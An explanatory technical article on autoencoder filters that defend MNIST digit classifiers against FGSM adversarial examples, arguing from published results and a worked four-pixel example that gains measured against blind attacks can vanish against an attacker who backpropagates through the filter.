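# Autoencoder filters for MNIST classifiers: why gains against a fixed FGSM attack may not survive an attacker who knows the filter

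## The digit classifier, the FGSM attack and the autoencoder filter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual targets are image classifiers, which can be made to label a 7 as a 3 by a change that would not trouble a human reader. One of the simplest defences is to clean each image with a second network before classifying it. This network is often an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and the defence is commonly tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Reported gains on MNIST are large, but they may not hold against an attacker who knows about the cleaning step. Much of the work dates from 2014 to 2021 and used networks that are tiny by the standards of 2026, but the same concern applies to newer filters built on image-generating diffusion models.

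### MNIST and a small classifier

LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They drew the digits from two collections of NIST, the US standards agency, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. Each image is a greyscale square of 28 by 28 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 255 (full ink). Researchers who study attacks usually divide these values by 255, so each image becomes a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1.

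MNIST digits are easy to classify. LeCun and colleagues list error rates of 12% for a plain linear classifier, around 3% for small networks and 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal, 2018) uses a classifier typical of those attacked in the filter literature. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 100 units and ten outputs, one per digit, with about 90,000 adjustable weights in total. It labels 98.00% of the test images correctly. The bare classifier is a classifier like this with no filter in front of it.

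The 10,000 MNIST test images are enough for the comparisons that matter here. Yadav and Bottou (2019) calculate in *Cold Case* that an error rate near 1% on this test set has a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, while attacks on an undefended classifier lower accuracy by ninety points or more.

### The loss, its gradient and a one-step attack

The classifier's last layer outputs ten probabilities that sum to one. A loss function J(θ, x, y) uses these probabilities to measure the error of a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct digit. This loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

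Training computes how the loss J changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can use the same calculation, with the weights held fixed, to find how J changes with each pixel. This gives the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, a list of 784 numbers. Each is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter, so the attacker darkens pixels with negative entries to raise the loss.

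Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, on this list:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image and x′ the attacked one. The sign function replaces each gradient entry with +1 or −1, or with 0 where the gradient is zero. The perturbation budget ε is the most any pixel may change. FGSM changes every pixel that has a nonzero gradient by the full ε, and the attacker then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 so that it remains a valid image.

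Such small changes do damage because they add up across pixels. If a unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have average magnitude m, a perturbation that matches their signs shifts the sum by ε × m × 784. At ε = 0.25 that is 196m, though no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. At this ε, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a single-layer classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The accuracy of Sahay and colleagues' classifier fell from 98.00% to 2.55%.

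For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the worst possible change within the budget. For a deep network, it extrapolates from the slope at one point, and the slope can change along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports markedly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. FGSM still works very well on undefended networks. But Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow, warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that it was not designed as a strong test of robustness and that no evaluation should rest on it alone.

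The choice of attack budget, ε, depends partly on what a human can still read. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it fair to expect a classifier to withstand ε = 0.25, about 64 of the 255 grey levels, because MNIST pixels are nearly binary. Sahay and colleagues tested values from 0 to 0.5 and judged that the perturbation becomes visible near 0.15. Above 0.5 the test is meaningless, because the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square.

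### Three stronger attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small FGSM-like steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving any pixel that has changed by more than the budget back to the limit. The budget is fixed, as in FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form of PGD standard. Its MNIST attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, within ε = 0.3.

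*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the CW attack, which looks for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty that disappears once the classifier scores that label highest. The attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, and the attacker searches for the value of c that gives the least distortion.

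DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary with another label, and repeats until the label changes. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. On one MNIST network, its average perturbation was a fifth as large as the one FGSM needed to fool the network on 90% of images.

A fixed-budget attack yields an accuracy at a given ε, while CW and DeepFool yield a distance for each image. Comparing the two kinds of result takes care, because the same attack name can mean different things in different papers. The "CW" results of Mądry and colleagues come from PGD with the CW loss, which has a fixed budget. Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, define both FGSM and PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the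 whole perturbation instead of a limit per pixel. An ε of 1.5 is modest as a Euclidean limit but would be absurdly large as a per-pixel limit.

Surviving a blind DeepFool attack is weak evidence that a filter is robust, even though DeepFool is the more precise attack on the bare classifier. DeepFool stops just past the boundary of the classifier it attacks, and Mahfuz and colleagues note that its images typically fail to fool a different classifier for that reason. A filter that shifts the image even slightly may push it back to the correct side.

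### The autoencoder as a filter

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps the 784 pixel values to a shorter list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to 784 pixel values. Sahay and colleagues used a code of 64 numbers. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the output pixels and the pixels of a target image. The target is the input itself in a plain autoencoder, while in a denoising autoencoder, the kind most filters use, the input may be a corrupted image and the target is always its clean original.

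The filter works because its code is narrow. Sixty-four numbers cannot describe every possible pattern of 784 pixels, so the network learns to encode what varies between real digits, such as slant, stroke width and the size of a loop. The code does not capture a speckle of small changes across the background, so the decoder tends to rebuild the digit without it. The defender does not have to change the classifier, which is a large part of the filter's appeal.

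*Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022), like other papers, uses the notation f(g(x)) for the filtered system, where g is the filter and f is the classifier. The image passes through g, and f labels the output. The combined system is also a function from 784 pixels to ten labels, but its boundaries between digits lie in different places from those of f.

### Blind and adaptive attackers

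A blind attacker doesn't know about the filter g and computes the perturbation on the classifier f alone. The defender then measures how often f(g(x′)) is right. An adaptive attacker knows about the filter and looks for a perturbation that makes f(g(x′)) wrong, for instance by following gradients through both g and f. Both attackers have the same perturbation budget.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes the defender's job as easy when the attacker moves first, because the defender can train on the attacks or design preprocessing that removes them. When the defender moves first, the defence has to cope with attacks devised in response to it. Testing a filter only on FGSM images made from the classifier without the filter covers only the easy case.

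The literature has no agreed names for the attacker who doesn't know about the filter and the attacker who does. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call the first a zero-knowledge adversary, or one who is "oblivious" to the defence, and the second a perfect-knowledge adversary. *AuxBlocks* (2019) uses "static" and "adaptive", and also calls the static case "partial white-box". Sahay and colleagues use "semi-white box" for an attacker who knows the classifier's architecture and training data but doesn't know about the filter. For the informed attacker, *DAFAR* (2021) uses "white-box", "adaptive" and "defense-aware" interchangeably, and *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) uses "white-adaptive".

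A third attacker, between these two, knows what kind of filter is in place but cannot inspect its weights. This attacker can train their own copy of the filter, called a surrogate, and attack that instead. Carlini and Wagner call this setting "limited-knowledge", and the 2024 paper calls it "gray-adaptive". *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) describes an attacker who trains a similar filter, joins it to the target classifier, and crafts the attack on the pair.

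Papers define "gray-box" inconsistently, so two filters with the same "gray-box accuracy" may have faced attackers with different knowledge of the defence. *DAFAR* uses the term only for an attacker who does not know about the defence. *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) lists three earlier definitions. In two of them the attacker is unaware of the defence, and in the third the attacker knows the defence strategy but not its parameters. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, found the same problem across image-classification attacks and attribute it to a lack of formal definitions of what the adversary knows.

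### Accuracy under one attack is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a system labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. For a filtered system,

robust accuracy = average over test images (x, y) of min over δ of 1[f(g(x + δ)) = y]

where δ ranges over every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε and leaves a valid image, and 1[…] equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum makes this a strict standard. A single harmful δ is enough to count the image as lost.

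Any real attack tries only some of the possible δ for each image. FGSM tries one, and other attacks may try a few thousand. If the system mislabels any of the results, it is not robust on that image. If it labels them all correctly, some other δ might still have succeeded. Accuracy under an attack is therefore never lower than robust accuracy, and may be higher. Even if every pixel could take only its two extreme allowed values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible perturbations, or roughly 10²³⁶.

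Mądry and colleagues measured this gap on a single network. They trained an MNIST classifier on images perturbed by PGD to make it resist such images, then tested it with increasingly strong attacks at ε = 0.3.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

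The network is the same in every row, and only the attacker's persistence differs. Even 89.3% is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that attacks can only give an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to obtain.

The gap between the weakest and the strongest attack here is about six points, on a network trained for the worst case, but it can be far larger. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. At that budget an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can get more than roughly one in ten right. About 60 of the 70 points were therefore due to the weakness of the attack.

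The blind FGSM test is even looser for a filter. It tries one δ per image, chosen to raise the loss of f, while the test evaluates f(g(x)). A high score means that g removes that δ, or changes it enough for f to classify the image correctly. The test omits every other perturbation within the same budget, including those that g would pass through intact or turn into a convincing picture of the wrong digit.

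## How a denoising autoencoder removes a fixed FGSM perturbation

In 2018, Sahay and colleagues at Purdue University built a filter that defeats a blind FGSM attack. Their experiment is a good example because it is easy to follow, and its results include the first sign of a weakness in the filter. Their networks were small, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 still train filters this way and test them against the same kind of attacker.

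### How the Purdue group trained the filter

The group trained the 100-100-10 classifier on MNIST for 100 passes through the data. They then computed an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.25 for each of the 60,000 training images, using the gradient of a 100-100-10 network. They paired each perturbed digit, as the input, with its clean original as the target. They added 60,000 more pairs in which the clean digit is both input and target, so the filter would also learn to leave unattacked images unchanged.

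The filter is a DAE with layers of 784, 256, 128, 64, 128, 256 and 784 units. That comes to about 485,000 weights, more than five times as many as the classifier has. Training adjusts them to lower the mean squared error

(1/784) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − g(x̃)ᵢ)²

where x is the clean digit, x̃ is the image that goes into the filter and g(x̃) is the image that comes out. After 150 passes the error had fallen to 0.0049. The square root of this is 0.07, so a typical output pixel was off by about 18 of the 255 grey levels. In the FGSM images a pixel could be off by 64.

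The group also trained a second, simpler autoencoder to compress images, using only clean digits and a single layer of k units, with k between 20 and 331. They discarded its decoder and fed the k numbers into a classifier with a narrower input layer. They tested this compression on its own and in a cascade, where the DAE cleans the image before the second autoencoder compresses it.

At ε = 0.25, the attack reduced the accuracy of the classifier alone to 2.55%, worse than guessing. With the DAE in front, accuracy was 95.96%, close to the 98.00% on clean images.

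Averaged over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.5, accuracy was 13.76% for the classifier alone, 95.55% with the DAE and 96.27% with the best cascade, which used an 80-number code. The classifier's average without a filter is well above 2.55% because the range includes clean images and very small perturbations. The range also includes budgets large enough for a competent attacker to erase the digit, so the filter's high average partly reflects how weak FGSM is at those budgets.

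Most of the benefit comes from the DAE. The cascade's lead over it is only 0.72 points, and that lead disappeared in the group's other test, which limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change per pixel. In that test, the DAE averaged 85.30% accuracy and the best cascade 85.23%, against 27.79% with no filter.

### Why the filter recovers the digit

Mean squared error has a known best answer. For any input x̃, the output with the lowest expected error is the average of all the clean images that could have led to x̃, weighted by how likely each one is:

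g*(x̃) = E[x | x̃]

Every perturbed image in the Purdue training set is a clean digit plus 0.25 · sign(∇ₓJ), with the gradient taken from one kind of classifier. The best way for the filter to reduce its loss is therefore to recognise that pattern and subtract it. The loss has no term for other perturbations or for whether the classifier labels the image correctly.

Sahay and colleagues describe the trained filter as a field of arrows. Each image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and clean digits occupy a thin region of that space. The arrow at each point x̃ leads to the filter's output g(x̃), and training turns the arrows towards the region of clean digits. But the training pairs fix the arrows only at the clean digits, where they should have zero length, and at the points that FGSM reaches from those digits at ε = 0.25. Everywhere else, the arrows depend on how the network interpolates.

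This probably explains why the filter, trained on perturbations of only one size, coped with every size the group tested, a result that might otherwise look like broad robustness. FGSM takes its gradient at the clean image, so for a given image and classifier the pattern of plus and minus signs is the same at every ε, and only its strength changes. A filter that has learned to recognize the pattern at ε = 0.25 can therefore remove it more easily at 0.1 or 0.4 than the change in ε suggests. An iterative attack such as PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so its pattern can change with ε.

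The filter's narrow code also helps, but much less by itself. The compression autoencoder is the closest thing to a control, because it has a narrow code but was not trained on attacked images. With a 40-number code, it reached 46.29% accuracy at ε = 0.25 and 51.09% on average, far better than no defence and far worse than the DAE. The comparison is imperfect because the compressor is a shallower network and its classifier takes the code as input instead of an image, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

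A filter trained on random noise falls in between. Bhatia, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Adversarial Defense*, trained a small convolutional DAE, which slides small filters over the image, on MNIST digits with added Gaussian noise. They then tested it on FGSM images computed on the bare classifier:

| ε | Bare classifier | With the Gaussian-trained filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.48% | 96.21% |
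| 0.2 | 30.30% | 89.88% |
| 0.3 | 8.38% | 68.04% |

This filter's training noise was matched to each budget, which gave it some advantage, but its accuracy still fell 28 points between ε = 0.1 and 0.3. The Purdue filter, trained on FGSM images, averaged above 95% over a wider range of ε. The classifiers differ, so the exact gap means little, but both experiments suggest that training on the attack helps a lot.

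Bhatia and colleagues also report higher figures, such as 77.35% at ε = 0.3, from a ten-fold procedure they call ensemble learning. For each fold they trained a new classifier and tested it on the denoised images. The attack had targeted the original classifier, so part of the improvement may come from testing a different one.

### A perturbation from a different classifier

Sahay and colleagues also tested an attacker who does not know the classifier's design and still does not know about the filter. This attacker trains a surrogate classifier on the same public data, with hidden layers of 200, 200 and 100 units, and computes FGSM on that. As expected, the attack was weaker against the bare classifier, whose average accuracy was 18.54%, compared with 13.76% in the first test. But it was much stronger against the filtered system. The DAE's average accuracy fell from 95.55% to 78.37%, and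 the best cascade reached only 79.88%.

The same reversal appears in a follow-up letter. Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2019), in *A Computationally Efficient Method for Defending Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks*, dropped the DAE's decoder and trained a new classifier directly on its 47-number code. They also changed the training mix so that half the perturbed images were at ε = 0.25 and half at 0.50. They measured retained accuracy, which is the number of correct labels as a share of those the classifier got right before the attack. They tested on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has greyscale clothing pictures in the same format.

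| Test (average accuracy) | Perturbation from the target's design: bare → filtered | Perturbation from a surrogate: bare → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, per-pixel limit, DAE (2018) | 13.76% → 95.55% | 18.54% → 78.37% |
| MNIST, Euclidean limit, DAE (2018) | 27.79% → 85.30% | 31.08% → 69.14% |
| MNIST, per-pixel limit, DAE code (2019) | 15.95% → 97.14% | 19.16% → 75.86% |
| Fashion-MNIST, per-pixel limit, DAE code (2019) | 17.33% → 85.52% | 26.47% → 63.30% |

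In every row the surrogate's perturbations do less damage to the bare classifier and more damage to the filtered system. In the top row the filtered system's error rate rises almost fivefold, from 4.45% to 21.63%, even though the attacker knows less. The filter's advantage depends heavily on which classifier the attacker uses, which suggests that the filter doesn't remove adversarial perturbations in general.

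Sahay and colleagues' explanation is that they trained the defence to remove noise proportional to the target classifier's gradient, and a surrogate has a different gradient. The surrogate's perturbations therefore land at points where training never determined the direction of the arrows. They conclude that an attacker could choose to attack a substitute model even with full access to the real one. A substitute is also quick to train, since their own target classifier took about two minutes.

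The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The compression autoencoder never saw an attack, so it cannot be fitted to any model's gradient. As the explanation predicts, its best average under the per-pixel attack fell only from 51.09% to 48.62% when the attacker switched to a surrogate. Under the Euclidean attack, however, its best average fell from 76.83% to 60.48%, about as much as the DAE's, so something besides fitting must have contributed. Perhaps the larger surrogate produces perturbations that look more like real changes to a digit, which a compressor would keep, but the group did not test this.

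Catak, Sivaslioglu and Sahinbas (2020), in *A Generative Model Based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning and Linear Classifier*, objected that training on corrupted data "requires a lot of adjustments" and might not generalise, though they did not test the Purdue filter. Their alternative was to train the downstream models on the reconstructions of a plain autoencoder.

The Purdue group later tried to broaden the training set for a filter on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Mahfuz and colleagues used perturbations from the target network and three variants of it, and kept a fourth variant for the attacker. That should help against surrogates of a similar design, but it offers no protection from an attacker who computes the perturbation through the filter itself. They report in the same 2021 paper that such attacks succeed.

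The 2019 letter also gives a reason for testing only FGSM. Stronger attacks take many steps, and the delay could expose someone who is tampering with images in real time. This reasoning is fair for attackers who alter images in transit, but it doesn't apply to those who prepare images in advance and so have no time limit.

### Variants and their cost on clean images

The classifier can read the DAE's code directly instead of its full output, as in the 2019 letter, which saves computation. A classifier with 47 inputs trained 2.43 times faster than one with 784, and its average retained accuracy was slightly higher, at 97.14% against 96.16%. Accuracy changes little over a broad range of code lengths. It was 97.20% with 157 numbers, 95.54% with 32 and 91.63% with 16, so the losses become serious only when the code is too short to describe a digit.

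A variational autoencoder adds randomness. Its encoder produces a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and its decoder builds the image from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Luo and Pfister (2018), in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, trained theirs on clean images only, so that it would not depend on a particular attack. Their attacker knew the classifier's weights but not about the defence. On MNIST, at the largest FGSM perturbation they tested (0.12), the filter raised accuracy from 40.8% to 84.5%, compared with 50.5% for JPEG compression, their main baseline.

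The same method did poorly on colour photographs. Luo and Pfister's classifier got 86.63% of clean CIFAR-10 images right. The largest perturbation reduced its accuracy to 9.4%, and the filter recovered only 23.3%. MNIST digits are light strokes on a plain background, so a filter can discard a lot of detail without losing the digit. Photographs contain fine texture that both the classifier and the attacker use.

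A filter also changes images that nobody has attacked. On MNIST the cost can be tiny: at Luo and Pfister's smallest perturbation, accuracy was 98.8% without the filter and 98.7% with it. It is larger on harder data. Mahfuz and colleagues measured accuracy with no attack at all:

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.06% | 90.44% |
| DAE | 83.57% | 88.59% |
| DAE, then compression | 86.12% | 84.66% |
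| DAE code fed to the classifier | 87.22% | 83.30% |
| Compression alone | 87.78% | 84.66% |

The defences rank differently on the two datasets, probably because the classifiers were trained differently. The plain DAE feeds a classifier that was not trained on filtered images. The other defences need a classifier that takes a shorter input. On Fashion-MNIST, the group trained that classifier from scratch on compressed images, so it could adapt to the filter's effects, but on CIFAR-10 they retrained only its first layer.

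The filter processes every image, attacked or not, and on clean Fashion-MNIST images the DAE lowers accuracy by 7.49 points. Against a blind CW attack, it raises accuracy by about 75 points, from 6.55% to 81.88%. With these figures, the filter improves overall accuracy only if at least one image in eleven is attacked, assuming every attacker is blind.

### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report gains from a denoising or reconstruction step, but in most of them the attacker did not know about the step. Bhatia and colleagues computed FGSM on the classifier alone and then passed the resulting images through the autoencoder, as the Purdue group had done seven years earlier.

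Khatun and Usman (2025), in *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations*, put a convolutional autoencoder in front of a quantum classifier, a simulated 10-qubit circuit that labels MNIST digits. They trained the autoencoder on perturbed images, with the clean images as targets. At ε = 0.3 the attack cut accuracy from 85% to almost zero, and the filter restored it to 80%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 70% to zero and recovered to 65%. They made all the perturbations with the quantum classifier alone and report no attack through the autoencoder, so the experiment can't support their presentation of the method as a path towards "fully robust" quantum machine learning.

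The strongest recent MNIST figures come from *Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Its filter is a transformer, a network that weighs every part of its input against the others. It takes the image and its wavelet components, which separate coarse shapes from fine detail, on the premise that attacks mostly disturb the fine detail. PGD reduced a 34-layer classifier's accuracy from 99.10% to 9.67%, and the full defence restored it to 98.37%.

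Much of that last improvement came from retraining the classifier on denoised images. Without retraining, accuracy under the same attack was 89.83%, which fits the pattern in the Fashion-MNIST figures above. Pramanick and colleagues tried four attacks, describe all of them as attacks on the classifiers, and report none that went through the denoiser. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, but it still doesn't account for the denoiser if it targets only the classifier.

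A DAE doesn't always do well, even against an attack made without knowledge of the filter. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) used a DAE based on an earlier defence called MagNet as a comparison method. They started from MNIST images that had already fooled the classifier and counted how many regained their original label. The autoencoder corrected 50.0% of the FGSM images, 62.1% of the CW images, and 76.0% and 58.1% of the images from two versions of an iterated FGSM attack. These figures can't be compared directly with test-set accuracy, which also counts images that the attack failed to get misclassified. Still, results for such attacks on MNIST vary widely, and a high score depends on how closely the filter's training matched the attack.

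The method Morimoto and colleagues propose does much better, correcting over 99% of the same images. It attacks the image a second time to push it back across the boundary that the first attack had only just crossed. This relies on the first attack having stopped close to the boundary, and they found the method much less reliable when an FGSM attacker aimed for a label to which the classifier assigned a low probability.

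The gains shrink outside digit classification. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) put a one-layer autoencoder in front of YOLOv5, a network that finds and labels objects in photographs. They perturbed the images with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture, which required no knowledge of the detector or the filter. The noise cut the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1, from 0.2890 to 0.1640, and the autoencoder raised it to 0.1700. The filter slightly lowered a stricter version of the score that demands accurate object outlines, which Song and colleagues attribute to fine detail lost in reconstruction. They state that they did not test an attacker who knows about the autoencoder.

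Testing on precomputed images is common for simpler filters too. *Evasion Attacks* (October 2026) reported a defence that rounds each MNIST pixel to one of 16 grey levels. The experiment reused PGD images made at ε = 0.15, so the attack took no account of the rounding. Rounding is also a weak filter at this budget, because the levels are about 0.067 apart and a change of 0.15 moves a pixel by two levels or more, which rounding cannot undo.

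*Keep It Real* (2025) tested filters that clean an image by compressing and rebuilding it, using both simple attacks and adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the filter. Some filters had held up mainly because they hid useful gradients, and these proved vulnerable to the adaptive attacks. Filters that rebuild especially realistic images lost only a little accuracy. The paper also describes how early work found JPEG compression, the defence Luo and Pfister used for comparison, very effective as a preprocessing step. Other researchers later bypassed it entirely by writing a version of JPEG that gradients can pass through.

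## How an attacker takes the filter into account

An autoencoder filter is trained by gradient descent, so gradients can pass through it without the rewriting that JPEG compression needs. An attacker who has the weights can backpropagate from the loss through the classifier, then through the filter, to the pixels.

### The gradient of the filtered system

A blind attacker computes ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), the slope of the classifier's loss at the image itself. In the filtered system the classifier receives z = g(x) instead of x, so the loss that matters is J(θ, g(x), y). The chain rule gives its slope with respect to the original pixels:

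∇ₓ J(θ, g(x), y) = D(x)ᵀ · ∇_z J(θ, z, y), at z = g(x)

D(x) is the filter's Jacobian, a 784 × 784 grid of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output pixel i changes as input pixel j gets brighter. The T means transpose, which swaps rows and columns so that the product has one number per input pixel. For input pixel j, that number is the sum, over all output pixels, of pixel j's effect on the output pixel times the output pixel's effect on the loss.

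Unlike the blind gradient, this gradient uses the classifier's slope at the cleaned image and weights it by how strongly the filter's output responds to each input pixel. If the filter hardly reacts to a pattern of changes, its Jacobian shrinks that pattern in the gradient, so the attacker uses little of the perturbation budget on it.

Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, computes the product directly, without writing out the 614,656 entries. With the 2018 Purdue filter in front, each attack step takes about six times as much arithmetic as a step on the classifier alone, which is still very little for networks of this size.

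The attacker joins the filter and the classifier into one model, with the filter first, then passes it to an unmodified FGSM, PGD or CW routine. Mahfuz and colleagues built their adaptive attacks this way, using a public attack library.

Their MNIST filter also illustrates the effect of the Jacobian. Its layers have 784, 256, 128, 81, 128, 256 and 784 units, and the only non-linear function is a final sigmoid that keeps each output between 0 and 1. Before the sigmoid, the output is Wx + b, where W is the product of six weight matrices. One layer has only 81 units, so W responds to changes in at most 81 dimensions of the input space. The filter completely removes any perturbation confined to the other dimensions, of which there are at least 703. This probably explains part of the filter's success against blind attacks. But the adaptive gradient is Wᵀ times another vector, so it always lies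 within the dimensions W responds to. The PGD attack in that paper moves along the gradient itself rather than its sign, so the filter discards almost none of the perturbation.

The same method works on much larger filters. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked a trained denoiser placed in front of a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The denoiser's designers had tested it only against attackers who did not know about it. Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD through both networks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 4/255 of its range. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the classifier gave every image the wrong label they had chosen for it.

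Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a similar case on MNIST in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defence kept only the largest frequency components of each image and rebuilt the image from them, much as an autoencoder does but without training. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy against an attacker who could change 55 pixels by any amount, but they had tested it only with images made to fool the classifier without the compression step. Tramèr and colleagues implemented the compression as a differentiable function, put it in front of the classifier and attacked the two together with a version of the CW attack. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels per image, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

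### A worked example with four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels, x = (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The first two form the left half and the last two the right half, so the image is brighter on the left. A linear classifier multiplies the pixels by the weights (3, −1, 1, −3) and adds the results:

1.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.4

A positive score means "left" and a negative one means "right". The attacker wants to push the score below zero.

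The gradient of the bare classifier's score is its list of weights. FGSM moves each pixel against the sign of its weight, so the perturbation is ε·(−1, 1, −1, 1). The score falls by 3ε + ε + ε + 3ε = 8ε, and the label changes once ε exceeds 0.05. At ε = 0.05 the image is (0.55, 0.65, 0.35, 0.45), and its left half is still clearly brighter. The classifier is fragile because it weights the pixels within each half unevenly.

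Filter A replaces pixels 1 and 2 by their average, and does the same with pixels 3 and 4. It leaves the clean image unchanged, so the score is still 0.4. The blind perturbation lowers one pixel in each pair and raises the other by the same amount, so the averages stay the same at every budget up to 0.4. Above that, pixels hit the limits of 0 and 1, but the score still never turns negative. A blind test would therefore show no breaking point for filter A.

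The chain rule gives a different answer. Filter A's Jacobian is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| z₂ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| z₄ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Multiplying the transpose of the filter's Jacobian by the classifier's gradient, (3, −1, 1, −3), gives the adaptive gradient (1, 1, −1, −1). The attacker therefore adds ε·(−1, −1, 1, 1), which darkens the left half of the input and brightens the right. This lowers the score by 4ε, so the attack succeeds above ε = 0.10.

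Filter A doubles the budget the attacker needs. This is the largest gain possible if the correct label depends only on which half is brighter, because an attacker with a budget of 0.10 can turn the whole image uniform grey at 0.5, and no classifier could then recover the label.

Filter B does what filter A does and then makes a correction. It first measures how much the image resembles an FGSM perturbation of this classifier:

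r = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/4

On the clean image r is 0, and on the blind attacker's image it is −ε. Filter B then subtracts 3r·(1, 1, −1, −1) from the averaged image, as a filter that has learned to undo FGSM might. When r is negative, this brightens the left half and darkens the right, which raises the score. After the blind attack the score is 0.4 + 12ε, so the classifier is more confident in the correct label than before the attack.

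For filter B, the chain rule gives the gradient (1, 1, −1, −1) − 3·(1, −1, 1, −1) = (−2, 4, −4, 2). The adaptive perturbation is ε·(1, −1, 1, −1), which is the blind perturbation with every sign reversed. It lowers the score by 12ε and succeeds when ε exceeds 0.033. At ε = 0.05, filter B turns the perturbed image into (0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55), a clean image of the wrong class.

| | Bare classifier | Filter A | Filter B |
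|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | (3, −1, 1, −3) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (−2, 4, −4, 2) |
| Score after the blind attack | 0.4 − 8ε | 0.4 | 0.4 + 12ε |
| Score after the adaptive attack | 0.4 − 8ε | 0.4 − 4ε | 0.4 − 12ε |
| Budget above which an attack succeeds | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.033 |

Filter A is the most robust of the three systems and filter B the least, although filter B ranks first in the blind test and the bare classifier last. These budgets are exact because all three systems are linear, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation for a linear system.

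The correction strength of 3 in filter B is arbitrary. With a strength of k, the blind attack raises the score by 4kε. The adaptive attack lowers it by 4ε if k is at most 1, and by 4kε if k is larger. A correction with k up to 1 therefore does not increase the damage from the adaptive attack, but any k above 2 makes the system weaker against it than the classifier alone. The score under the blind attack rises steadily with k, so it does not show where the harm begins.

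### Label leaking

Filter B works against the blind attack because the perturbation reveals the true label. FGSM uses the true label y to choose the direction of the perturbation. It adds ε·(−1, 1, −1, 1) to a "left" image, which makes r negative, and the opposite pattern to a "right" image, which makes r positive. The filter can therefore recover the true label from the sign of r. An adaptive attacker makes the sign of r indicate the wrong class by adding the pattern that FGSM would have added to an image of the other class.

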